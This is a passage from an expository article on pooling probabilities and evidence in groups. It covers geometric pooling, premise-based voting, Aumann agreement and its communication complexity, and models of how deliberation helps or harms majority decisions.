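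They assume a common prior p that gives every state ω a positive probability. Member i learns that the true state is in some set Eᵢ, and so reports p(ω)/p(Eᵢ) for the states in Eᵢ and 0 for all others. The weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one. The proof takes two steps:

1. If a state is outside any member's Eᵢ, that member reports 0 for it, so the geometric pool is also 0.
2. If a state is in every Eᵢ, the weighted product of its reports is p(ω) / (p(E₁)^w₁ × … × p(Eₙ)^wₙ). The denominator is the same for all such states, so rescaling leaves them in proportion to their prior probabilities, which is what updating on all the evidence does.

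If both coins land heads, the probabilities are as follows:

| | Both heads | Only Ruth's heads | Only Sam's heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Linear average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Geometric pool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric pool assigns probability 1 to a match, although Ruth and Sam each assign it 1/2. The linear average still assigns it 1/2, because it gives positive probability to states that one of them has ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart show that linear pooling with positive weights always fails in this setting unless all the members have the same evidence.

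The same method works for the three inspectors. After two flags and a clean result, averaging their log odds that the part is faulty gave a probability of 0.452. If they instead report probabilities for all 16 combinations of the part's condition and the three test results, the geometric pool gives the correct 0.754. The weights don't matter, even if the best-informed inspector has the smallest, because a zero from any inspector rules out a combination regardless of that inspector's weight.

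For that reason, Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, doubt that the theorem offers much support for geometric pooling in particular. Harmonic pooling, which uses a different kind of average, gives the same result. So does a rule that depends only on which states a colleague has ruled out.

When members have different priors, geometric pooling gives the same result as pooling those priors and then updating on all the evidence. A member who wants only a colleague's evidence, and not a share of the colleague's prior, needs another rule.

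Their most practical objection is that such detailed reports already disclose the evidence. Someone who has watched 20 coin tosses would have to state probabilities for more than a million sequences. It would be easier to say how the coin landed. If two people instead report only their probabilities for the coin's possible biases, geometric pooling gives their data half its proper weight, as it did with the two trial runs of an AI model. Multiplying their probabilities gives the data full weight if they pool once, but if they pool again after more tosses, it counts the earlier tosses twice. Suppose one person sees heads and then tails, the other sees tails both times, and they pool after each toss. Multiplying treats these four tosses as six, two of them heads, so the share of heads is a third instead of a quarter.

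### Voting on premises

A group can also avoid the problem by asking about the premises, the facts from which the answer (the conclusion) follows. For the coins, the premises are how each coin landed. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) gives an example with the same logic. A country should expand its army if it faces a threat from only the north or only the south. It should not do so if it faces neither threat, or if it faces both and so could not defend itself against a coordinated attack.

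Jurors can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they vote on guilt directly or on each fact separately. Suppose a defendant is guilty if and only if two facts hold. A third of the jurors believe both, a third believe only the first, and a third believe only the second. If they vote on guilt, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each fact, they accept both by two to one, which implies a conviction.

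De Clippel and Eliaz compared how well voting on premises and voting on the conclusion use evidence when members share a goal, vote strategically and each have noisy evidence about every premise. They proved that voting on premises can do at least as well under any majority requirement short of unanimity. Members can reproduce any result they could achieve by voting on the conclusion if they agree on one set of premise votes that means "yes" and another that means "no".

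Voting on premises can also do strictly better. In one of their examples, three members should act if at least two of three premises hold. In 40 per cent of cases, only the first and third hold. Each member then has a 1/2 chance of noticing both, a 1/4 chance of noticing only the first, and a 1/4 chance of noticing only the third. In another 30 per cent, only one of those two premises holds. Everyone sees the premises correctly except when both the first and third hold.

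If the members vote honestly on the conclusion, they are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the best strategy that all three could follow reduces this to 17.2 per cent. If they vote honestly on the premises, they are wrong only 12.5 per cent of the time. A member who notices only the first premise would vote against acting if the vote were on the conclusion, but in a vote on the premises still contributes what they know about the first.

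De Clippel and Eliaz also proved that this advantage almost always disappears as the group grows, because strategic votes on the conclusion become almost certain to be right. The coins are an exception. Suppose half of a large electorate has seen Ruth's coin and the other half has seen Sam's. The share of "yes" votes is the sum of the two halves' contributions, so the shares in the two matching cases add up to the same total as the shares in the two cases without a match. The share therefore can't be above the required majority in both matching cases and below it in both of the others, however people vote. Two separate votes, each among the people who saw one coin, do show whether the coins match.

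The same idea works with probabilities. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose pooling the probabilities of basic events first and using the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. The answer still depends on the pooling rule. If both coins land heads, Ruth gives her own coin a probability of 1 of being heads and Sam's coin 1/2, while Sam gives Ruth's coin 1/2 and his own 1. Averaging gives 0.75 for each coin, which makes the probability of a match 0.625 if the group treats the coins as independent. The product rule gives 1 for each coin and for a match. It is exact because the evidence about each coin, taken separately, is conditionally independent.

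### Signs of complementary evidence

Ruth and Sam agree and are perfectly calibrated, so the group couldn't tell from disagreement or a calibration plot that their evidence is complementary. The form of the question is a better clue, because evidence is often complementary when the claim concerns a relation between things that different people know about, such as whether a part fits a machine, whether two witnesses describe the same car, or whether a drug is safe to take with one that another doctor prescribed.

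Another clue is that people with plainly relevant knowledge still report the prior. A clerk who has read the order form should know something about whether the delivery is right, so a report of 50 per cent suggests that the clerk lacks the other half of the evidence. The group can check by asking how the clerk's probability would change after seeing the delivery. If the form were irrelevant, the clerk would react to the delivery in the same way whatever the form said. Ruth's probability would go to 1 or 0 after she learned Sam's result, depending on her own coin.

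A group with past cases can estimate the reporting loss. It finds the rule that best predicts the outcomes from the members' reports, gives one capable person all the evidence, and compares the person's predictions with the rule's on cases that it didn't use to choose the rule. If the person predicts much better than the rule, the loss is probably large. A small advantage is less conclusive, because the person's own mistakes can hide the loss, as the smaller Qwen model's did.

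Groups should also be careful about judging sources one at a time, since someone who tested each coin separately would discard both. *Informational Substitutes (2017)* shows that when a limited budget forces a choice among pieces of evidence that are substitutes, a fast algorithm can find a selection worth at least 63 per cent of the best one, but for complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without trying exponentially many combinations.

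*Informational Substitutes* also analyses prediction markets, in which traders earn money by moving a price closer to the truth. They rush to trade if their evidence is strongly substitutable, but wait as long as possible if it is strongly complementary. A price that moves only shortly before the market closes may therefore also be a sign of complementary evidence, although late news would have the same effect.

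## Exchanging probabilities until the group agrees

Suppose two inspectors share one test, each also has a private test, and both report 0.467. A listener can't tell from these reports whether the shared test flagged the part, but each inspector saw the shared result and can use it to infer the colleague's private result. If the shared test flagged the part and both private tests were clean, each inspector then moves to 0.338. If the shared test was clean and both private tests flagged the part, each moves to 0.754. Members who announce probabilities, update on what they hear and announce again can therefore recover evidence that no rule could extract from their first reports.

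If the members share a prior and update correctly, the exchange always leads them to agree, but not always on the pooled-evidence probability. Ruth and Sam, for example, agree on 1/2 from the start and never learn whether their coins match.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

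Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example of Aumann's shows, adapted here to cards. Someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each judge the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ben knows Ann's probability, because it is 1/2 for every card. Ann knows Ben's, because a low card can't be the 4. But Ben can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Ann wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Ben therefore can't be sure that Ann knows his probability, so their probabilities are not common knowledge and can differ.

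Now let them take turns to announce:

| Card | Claim | Ann's first announcement | Ben's first | Ann's second | Ben's second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | False | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | False | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | True | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ben learns nothing from Ann's first announcement. When he announces 1/3, Ann can rule out the 4. She then repeats 1/2, and this time Ben does learn something, because she would have dropped to 0 if the card were the 3. He concludes that the card is low and moves to 1/2, which is also the probability given their pooled evidence.

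To prove the theorem, let M be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge, such as "the card is low" at the end of this exchange. M consists of whole groups of possibilities that Ann can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the claim is q₁, then her probability is q₁ in each of those groups. The claim's probability given M is an average over the groups, so it is also q₁. M also consists of whole groups of possibilities that Ben can't tell apart, so if it is common knowledge that his probability is q₂, the same reasoning shows that the claim's probability given M is q₂. Hence q₁ = q₂.

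### What later announcements reveal

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of evidence will reach the same probability if they keep announcing their probabilities to each other and revising them in response. An announcement can change someone's probability only by ruling out a possibility, and there are finitely many to rule out, so the revisions must eventually stop.

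Later announcements can show how much evidence the earlier ones were based on. Aumann describes two people who consider every bias of a coin equally likely and want the probability that the next toss will be heads. One has seen three heads in four tosses and the other one head in four, so they announce 0.667 and 0.333. They would have announced the same numbers after seeing a single head and a single tail, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. If each was equally likely to see one toss or four, they move to 0.552 and 0.448. Someone who had seen only one toss, which landed heads, would have moved to 0.480 instead of 0.552, so the second announcements show that each person saw four tosses. Both then know that there were four heads in eight tosses, and they agree on 0.5.

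Members can also appear to agree long before they have finished exchanging probabilities. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows how to construct such cases. A small example uses a table of 80 equally likely parts, where the first inspector sees only the part's row and the second sees only its column.

| | Column I | Column II | Column III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 12 parts, 9 faulty | none | 24 parts, none faulty |
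| Row B | none | 3 parts, all faulty | 9 parts, none faulty |
| Row C | 24 parts, none faulty | 8 parts, all faulty | none |

Suppose the part is in row A and column I. The first inspector announces 1/4, which is the share of faulty parts in every row. The second also announces 1/4. Although the two numbers match, the first can now tell that the part is in column I, because the second would have announced 1 in column II and 0 in column III. The first therefore changes to 3/4, and the second then agrees.

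With larger tables, the two people can repeat 1/4 any number of times before jumping to a different probability. The 1982 paper also shows that two people can repeat conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove in the later paper that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two perfectly rational people, provided that once someone announces 0 or 1, everyone says the same from then on. An outsider therefore can't tell from the transcript of one conversation whether the speakers updated correctly or whether they have finished updating.

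### How long agreement takes

Convergence would have little practical value if it took as long as describing all the evidence. In 2005 the computer scientist Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, set out expecting to find that honest, rational people disagree because the necessary conversation is too long. The results pointed the other way. For two people to differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

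1 / (δε²)

announcements, however much each of them knows. To agree within 0.25 in three quarters of cases, they need at most 64.

The proof tracks their expected squared loss. Suppose Ann announces her probability and Ben updates. Ben now knows Ann's number as well as his own evidence, so his expected loss is lower than hers by exactly the average squared difference between her announcement and his new probability. If they still differ by more than ε in at least a share δ of cases, this average is at least δε². The same holds when Ben announces and Ann updates, so each announcement before they agree lowers the loss by at least δε². Since the loss starts at 0.25 or less and can't fall below zero, they need at most a quarter as many announcements as Aaronson's bound allows, or 16 in the example.

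Probabilities can have endless decimals, so the announcements might be long. Aaronson's second protocol limits them to two bits each. It uses an imaginary observer, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. Ann and Ben can both calculate Charlie's probability. On her turn, Ann says "high" if her own probability is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Ben does the same on his turn. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²) and does not grow with the amount of evidence. Aaronson does not try to keep the constant small in his proof, which allows up to 3,072/(δε²) messages, or almost 200,000 in the example.

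Taking turns to state probabilities isn't always the fastest method. In one of Aaronson's examples, two people need almost 1/ε² announcements because each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. One short, deliberately noisy message from each person would be enough. The result also extends to groups of N people who pass messages through a network in which any two members are at most d steps apart. The number of messages they need grows no faster than Nd²/(δε²). *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives similar bounds for people who forecast several quantities at once.

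Members can agree after so little communication because agreeing requires less than pooling their evidence. Two people may need to exchange about as many bits as one of them holds to calculate an arbitrary function of their evidence, even roughly.

### When agreement is also accurate

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that the agreed probability can differ from the pooled-evidence probability, but that such cases are rare. If the probabilities were picked at random, then with probability 1 different evidence would lead to different numbers, and a single round of announcements would reveal all the evidence. This holds only if people announce exact numbers, because rounding can hide the differences, as it did with the slightly biased coins.

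Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition that makes agreement accurate even when announcements are vague. Let a be Ann's evidence and b Ben's, and suppose the conversation has so far revealed only that a lies in some set S and b in some set T. Write L for the expected squared loss, within those sets, of the best forecast from the information in brackets. The condition, called rectangle substitutes, is that for every S and T

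L(S, b) − L(a, b) ≤ L(S, T) − L(a, T)

Under this condition, learning the rest of Ann's evidence is worth no more to someone who already knows Ben's evidence than to someone who knows only what the conversation has revealed. The name comes from a table with Ann's possible evidence in the rows and Ben's in the columns, in which S and T pick out a rectangle. For two inspectors with separate tests, the left side is 0.180 − 0.1575 = 0.0225 and the right side is 0.210 − 0.180 = 0.030, so the condition holds. For the two coins, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so it fails.

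Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the condition holds and the average squared difference between Ann's and Ben's probabilities is at most 4ε, then the average squared difference between each of their probabilities and the probability based on their pooled evidence is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound holds however Ann and Ben came to agree.

To see why, divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. Since Ann and Ben nearly agree, their probabilities usually fall in the same interval, so telling Ben which interval Ann's is in would teach him almost nothing. The rest of Ann's evidence would be of little value to an observer who knows only her interval, because it could move the observer's probability only within that interval. By the substitutes condition, it is no more valuable to Ben, so he has little to gain from either part of her evidence. Narrower intervals reduce the value of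 the second part but make the two probabilities more likely to fall in different intervals. Choosing the width that best balances these effects gives the cube root.

The guarantee is numerically weak. It improves on what is true of any calibrated forecast only if the typical difference between Ann and Ben is below 0.008. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, they would have to agree to within about 0.00006. However, if the substitutes condition fails by at most δ on average, the bound on the error rises by only δ.

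Conditionally independent signals are not always substitutes under squared loss. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and two independent tests each flag 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy ones. The first test lowers the expected squared loss by 0.0007 and the second by a further 0.0029, because one flag raises the probability of disease only to 8 per cent, while two raise it to 45 per cent.

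Under log loss this can't happen, and Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove a simpler guarantee. Suppose the members' evidence is conditionally independent, and after some conversation no member's remaining evidence would, on its own, lower the expected log loss by more than ε. Then the remaining evidence of all n members together would lower it by at most nε, because conditionally independent pieces of evidence never lower the expected loss by more together than the sum of their separate reductions. Before the three inspectors speak, for example, each test alone would lower the expected loss by 0.067, and all three together would lower it by 0.175, which is less than the sum of 0.201. Conversation doesn't break the conditional independence, so the same inequality applies to the evidence members have not yet revealed. With exact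 announcements one round is enough anyway, so the guarantee matters most when members say only "high" or "low".

In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) report a result they proved with Allan Sly. If the members' evidence is conditionally independent and they all arrive at exactly the same probability B, then B is the pooled-evidence probability, however they reached it. Each member knows the log likelihood ratio of their own evidence and still assigns B, so among all the cases in which the group agrees on a particular B, that ratio is uncorrelated with the pooled-evidence probability. The sum of all the members' log likelihood ratios must then be uncorrelated with it too. But the pooled-evidence probability always rises with that sum, so the two can be uncorrelated only if neither varies. The pooled-evidence probability is therefore the same in every case with the same B,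 and must equal B.

### Agreeing on votes

Agreement on a decision is much weaker evidence that the group has used what it knows than agreement on a probability. Mossel and Tamuz imagine a "Senate" of a hundred people within a larger population, where each person's private evidence is right two thirds of the time. Everyone learns what the Senate decided and nothing else about other people's evidence. The Senate's decision outweighs any one person's evidence, so everyone follows it, and the chance of a mistake stays the same however large the population is. With a Senate of three, a million people could all agree and be right only 74 per cent of the time.

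Repeated public voting does better than a single vote. *Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) describes a hiring committee that interviews a candidate who is equally likely to be good or bad. A good candidate impresses 90 per cent of interviewers and a bad one 60 per cent, so a large committee that votes once on its impressions would hire the candidate in either case. If the members see that only about 60 per cent voted in favour, they realize that the candidate is bad and vote against hiring in the second round.

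Mossel and Tamuz prove that repeated voting always ends in unanimity if everyone sees all the votes and the evidence is conditionally independent and can be of any strength within a continuous range. The chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the group grows, even with only two rounds of voting. Repetition also lets strong evidence count, because a member who keeps voting against the majority shows they have a good reason.

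Even so, the final vote isn't always for the option that the pooled evidence supports. In some cases, strengthening the evidence for an option turns the eventual consensus against it, which could never happen if the group pooled all its evidence. If the same members announced probabilities instead, they would reach the right answer in one round.

### Repeated averaging

Members can also reach a consensus without working out what anyone's report reveals. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each member repeatedly replaces his or her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people he or she listens to, including his or her own. As Mossel and Tamuz explain, if everyone is connected, directly or through others, the opinions converge to

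consensus = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the initial opinions. The weights α sum to one and depend only on who listens to whom and how much. If listening is mutual and everyone weights the people they hear equally, a member's α is proportional to the number of people that member hears, counting the member too.

If the three inspectors sit in a row and each listens only to those in adjacent seats, the final weights on their reports are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. With reports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, they settle on 0.429 if the inspector with the clean result sits in the middle and 0.486 if that inspector sits at an end. The pooled-evidence probability is 0.754 in both cases.

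The inspectors' consensus is a linear average. It has all the faults described earlier, and its weights reflect the seating plan instead of the evidence. Further rounds bring the inspectors closer together but add no evidence. A Bayesian inspector who hears 0.6 infers a flag and multiplies the odds by 3.5, then ignores the number when a neighbour repeats it.

Averaging can still help a large group choose between two options. If each person's initial vote is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and no one has much more influence than the others, the average vote will probably fall on the right side of 1/2. Mossel and Tamuz show that, for a group of a given size, this is most likely when everyone has equal influence.

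### What the exchange requires

If members have different priors, they may exchange all their evidence and still disagree, like the inspectors who began at 0.10 and 0.50. The greater danger is to assume a common prior when there isn't one. For example, suppose an inspector who began at 0.50 sees a flag and announces 0.78. A colleague who thinks everyone began at 0.30 would infer from this announcement a likelihood ratio of 8.2 instead of 3.5.

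Aumann recognized that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. This might be evidence against the idea that rational people share a prior, or it might mean that people suspect one another of systematic errors. Aaronson found that the length of the conversation is not the obstacle to agreement. He attributes the disagreement to different priors, and argues that having different priors is part of what makes two people different.

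Members also have to know how one another's evidence could have arisen, or they can't tell what an announcement reveals. Aumann and Aaronson argue that in theory this requires no extra assumption, because a full description of the world includes what each person observes. In practice people have to guess. If the two people with four coin tosses each assumed that the other had seen only one, they would move to 0.571 and 0.429. Each would then be puzzled, because someone who had seen only one toss and made the same assumption would have announced 0.5.

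Calculating the probabilities can be far harder than exchanging them. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power can imitate the exchange by sampling possible states of the world and adding a little noise to their messages. The computation required doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Conditional independence makes the problem much easier. In the repeated votes that Mossel and Tamuz study, each member's computation time is proportional to the number of members times the number of rounds.

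Finally, members have to be willing to reveal what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck show that in a prediction market based on log loss, a trader's expected payment equals the information that the trade adds, so traders with complementary evidence wait. Suppose Ruth can trade both before and after Sam, who will say how his coin landed. She earns nothing for her own result if she reveals it first and a full bit if she waits. Their analysis allows traders to withhold evidence but not to mislead, so it does not cover someone like the inspector who exaggerates to get more parts scrapped.

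### Detecting a false consensus

It takes a record of many conversations to show whether a group is updating correctly. People who update correctly can't predict which way their estimates will move next, because if they could, they would already have moved them. Aaronson, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a consequence that few people expect when they enter an argument. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice puts it at 90. If they share a prior and update correctly, Alice should expect her announcement to bring Bob to 90 per cent on average, although in any one case he might end up above or below that.

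A group can therefore check whether announcements a member has already heard predict that member's next change of mind. If members keep drifting towards opinions they heard several rounds ago, they are probably averaging. Another sign of averaging is that their probabilities never move outside the range already announced. Two inspectors who both announce 0.6 should both move to 0.84 if their flags came from separate tests. If they stay at 0.6, either they saw the same test or they are ignoring the evidence behind each other's reports.

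Ruth and Sam would pass these checks because they update perfectly. Continuing the conversation sometimes exposes a false consensus like theirs. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under rectangle substitutes, people who are close to agreement stay fairly close on average, whatever they say next. Without that condition, as Aaronson notes, people can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply. If a group's agreements often break down when its members say more, their evidence probably contains complements, and they shouldn't trust the agreements that have held so far.

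But Ruth and Sam could repeat 1/2 forever, so a consensus may still be false even if repeating the announcements doesn't change it. Asking about a related claim can help. If both state a probability that Sam's coin landed heads, Ruth says 1/2 and Sam says 0 or 1, which immediately shows that Sam has evidence Ruth lacks.

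## When discussing the evidence improves the decision

In a discussion, people can share observations and arguments as well as numbers, which can remove reporting loss that no pooling rule can. For example, Ruth and Sam need only say how their coins landed.

In the ideal discussion, every member shares everything they know and everybody understands it, so members with a common prior all reach the pooled-evidence probability. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) shows that a vote at that point is unanimous and as reliable as the evidence allows. The group can then combine its opinions with any rule that leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. The product rule doesn't meet this condition. For example, if three inspectors tell one another about their two flags and one clean result, each reports 0.754, but the product rule counts every test three times and gives 0.994.

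Real discussions fall short of this. Ding and Pivato point out that a member's evidence may include a whole education and career, which nobody could describe in a meeting. Members therefore share only a selection, and a poor selection can leave the group worse off than if nobody had spoken.

### A model of partial sharing

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The evidence comes from a fixed set of sources, such as witness reports or legal arguments. Each source supplies one item, a number whose sign shows which option it favours and whose size shows how strongly. Each member knows some of the items, adds them up and votes for the option the total favours.

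In the basic version, the two options are equally likely beforehand. The items are conditionally independent, and each follows a normal distribution with variance σ² and a mean of 1 or −1, depending on which option is correct. An item's log likelihood ratio is then proportional to its value, so adding up the items is the correct way to combine them under Bayes' rule. Someone who knew all m items would be right with probability Φ(√m/σ). If σ is 2, this is 69.1 per cent for one item and 86.8 per cent for five.

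In the discussion, each member shares each item they know with some probability, and those who didn't know a shared item then absorb it with some probability. These probabilities can differ between items, because a statistic is easier to pass on than a complicated argument, and between members, because some people explain or listen better than others.

### Two jury theorems

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove two theorems in which no majority can be more accurate than someone who knows every item of evidence. Even that person is sometimes wrong, because the complete evidence is sometimes misleading. Condorcet's theorem instead implies that a large enough group is almost always right, which makes discussion seem unnecessary.

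Suppose each member knows each of the m items of evidence with a probability that exceeds 2^(−1/m) by at least some fixed margin. Then, without discussion, the majority's accuracy approaches the ceiling as the group grows. For five items, the threshold is about 0.87. Since 0.87^5 is about 1/2, members above the threshold know all five items more than half of the time, so most members of a large group have the complete evidence.

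Discussion gives members who didn't know an item at the start another chance to learn it. Let a be the probability that a member knows an item beforehand and b the probability of absorbing it once someone shares it. For m items, the majority's accuracy now approaches the ceiling if (1 − a)(1 − b) is below 1 − 2^(−1/m) by a fixed margin, and if new members keep contributing as the group grows. For five items the limit is 0.129. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a is only 0.2 but b is 0.85, so the product is 0.12. Each member of a large group then ends up knowing any given item 88 per cent of the time and all five 53 per cent of the time.

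The condition is still demanding, because with twenty items, members would have to end up with each one about 97 per cent of the time. But a group that falls short may come close to the ceiling.

Discussion spreads what some member already knows, while recruiting more members makes it more likely that somebody knows a given item. If nine members each independently know an item with probability 0.2, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them knows it. Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe an extended model in which the arguments already raised can lead members to discover a new one.

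### Three ways a vote wastes evidence

Suppose three of five members know the same item of evidence, worth +2, and the other two each know a separate item worth −2. The vote is three to two in favour, although the three items sum to −2. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this overcounting widespread evidence. They measure the risk by how unevenly the items are spread among people. For each pair of items, they divide the difference in the number of people who know them by the average of the two numbers. If three people know one item and one person knows the other, the result is 2/2 = 1.

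Votes also don't account for how strong each member's evidence is. If three members each know one item, worth +1, +1 and −3, they vote two to one in favour even though the total is −1. Weighting votes by competence doesn't help if the member with the strong item is no better informed than the others on most questions, but telling the others about the item does help.

The third failure is neglecting complementary evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example from Barelli and colleagues, in which a committee should accept a political candidate whose position is within 10 points of the centre. Each member has a noisy impression of that position. If one member's impression is 15 points left of centre and another's is 15 points right, each would reject the candidate, but their impressions together suggest a centrist.

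Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, if nobody forgets anything, discussion never creates new cases of this last failure among items the group already had, because members can only gain access to combinations they were missing. Discussion usually reduces inequality, because poorly informed members catch up. It can reduce overcounting, but it can also increase it, because an item that everybody hears about may end up with far more influence than the items nobody mentions.

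### When discussion makes the majority worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated groups of nine members with σ = 2, mostly with five items, and ran each setting a million times. In their baseline settings, all members shared a substantial part of what they knew, and the chance of sharing an item and the chance of absorbing one were each the same for every member and item. Discussion raised the majority's accuracy in all of these settings. They also found four kinds of setting where discussion lowered it, in each case because of overcounting.

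One exception is that sharing evidence can make the majority less accurate when members know entirely different things. Suppose each of the nine members knows one item that nobody else knows. Each is right 69.1 per cent of the time, and because their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.0 per cent of the time. If one member then explains an item to everyone, the other eight are each right 76.0 per cent of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 79.7 per cent because that item, if misleading, can now sway eight more votes. The table shows what happens as more members explain their items to everyone.

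| Members who explain their item | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 79.7% |
| 3 | 82.6% |
| 5 | 86.8% |
| 7 | 90.7% |
| 9 | 93.3% |

At least seven of the nine members must speak for discussion to improve the majority's decision. Once five have spoken, the speakers all have the same evidence, so they vote alike and outvote the rest, and the silent members' evidence doesn't affect the result. If each member speaks with probability 1/2, the majority is right 85.8 per cent of the time, which is still worse than without discussion.

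This case is unusually favourable to voting without discussion. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider such neatly separated evidence artificial, and argue that classic jury theorems understate the value of discussion because they implicitly assume that evidence is separated in this way. The nine members could also reach 93.3 per cent without talking, by reporting their probabilities and combining them with the product rule.

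Low participation can do the same harm when members' evidence overlaps. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, members share each item they know with a probability of 0.1 but readily absorb what they hear. Very few items are shared, and everyone then relies on them. If the only item shared is misleading, it can overturn a correct majority even though the evidence as a whole was sound.

The remaining exceptions arise when a few items of evidence dominate the vote because they are much easier to share or absorb than the others. For example, anybody can quote a sales figure, but an experienced engineer may be unable to explain why a machine sounds wrong. And even when members present all their evidence, listeners may remember only one vivid story.

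From these results, Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that discussion improves majority decisions from any plausible starting point if it is participatory and neutral. Discussion is participatory if everyone shares a substantial part of what they know, though members needn't contribute equally, and neutral if no item of evidence has an advantage. The conjecture rests on simulations, and the case of nine members with private items shows that a substantial part may have to be well over half.

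### Disclosing evidence in rounds

Ding and Pivato model who chooses to speak in a discussion. Each member has several equally reliable yes/no observations and can see how the others would currently vote. Explaining an observation takes effort, so members do it only if they disagree with the current majority, and they choose observations that support their present view. They may change sides as they hear more. The discussion ends when nobody who disagrees with the majority has anything left to say.

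If members speak one at a time and everyone updates immediately, the group always reaches the decision that all the evidence supports, under three conditions. No two members may have the same observation. At least one member's private observations must be evenly balanced, so that the others have someone to persuade. And the public evidence must either be balanced at the start or have someone who disagrees with it. If all the dissenters speak in the same round, Ding and Pivato can guarantee the right decision only under stricter conditions, including that at most four members have observations that aren't balanced. Otherwise, a lot of one-sided evidence revealed at once can leave the group with the wrong answer.

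*Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) gives an example in which discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong consensus. Three items of evidence favour option A and two favour option B, and all five count equally. Two members each know a different item for A. The third knows the remaining item for A and both items for B. The first two correctly prefer A, but the third prefers B and presents both items for it. The other two now know one item for A and two for B, so everyone supports B and nobody has a reason to mention the evidence for A.

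Under Ding and Pivato's one-at-a-time rules, the same group chooses A. After the first item for B, the other two members are undecided, so they have a reason to answer with an item for A. This prompts the second item for B, which prompts another for A, and then the evidence for B runs out.

When dissenters disclose all their evidence at once, the option with less initial support benefits. Chingoma and Haret prove that, with two options and no overlap in the evidence, such a discussion always corrects a wrong initial majority but can also overturn a correct one. If undecided members stay silent, the better option needs n times as many items of evidence as the other to rule this out for every distribution of evidence among n members. Most cases need far fewer. In simulations with ten members and 30 items for the worse option, the better option won almost every time once it had about 90 items,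 although the guarantee requires 300. It won less often when a few members held most of the evidence for the worse option.

The speaking order can also decide the outcome. In another example from Chingoma and Haret, three members each know one item for A, and two members each know one for B. If the supporters of A speak first, they all agree and so disclose nothing. The supporters of B then disclose both their items, and the supporters of A switch to B. In the reverse order, A wins. Chingoma and Haret show that letting supporters of the worse option speak first guarantees the right result if nobody starts out undecided. However, the organizer would have to know already which option is worse, and would then have little need for the discussion.

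In a more useful procedure, the group keeps a tally of the items disclosed for each option. Members reveal one item at a time, and only for an option that isn't ahead, so the public evidence for the two options never differs by more than one item. If undecided members also reveal items for the option that is behind, the better option wins regardless of the order in which members speak. If the discussion ended with the worse option level or ahead, every member would have at least as many undisclosed items for the worse option as for the better one. That is impossible if the better option has more items in total.

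The guarantee fails if undecided members stay silent. Suppose one member knows an item of evidence for B and two others each know an item for A. The first discloses the item for B, the others become undecided and say nothing, and B wins. The guarantee also fails with three or more options, and Chingoma and Haret leave the right speaking order for that case as an open problem.

### What reasons add to a forecast

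A vote reveals so little that almost any explanation seems likely to add something. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives explanations a harder test by comparing them with exact probabilities. In its model, experts report in turn, and each expert's evidence consists of independent pieces, some of which other experts also have. A forecast alone reveals only the combined strength of an expert's pieces, while an explanation reveals the pieces themselves, so later experts can count each one once.

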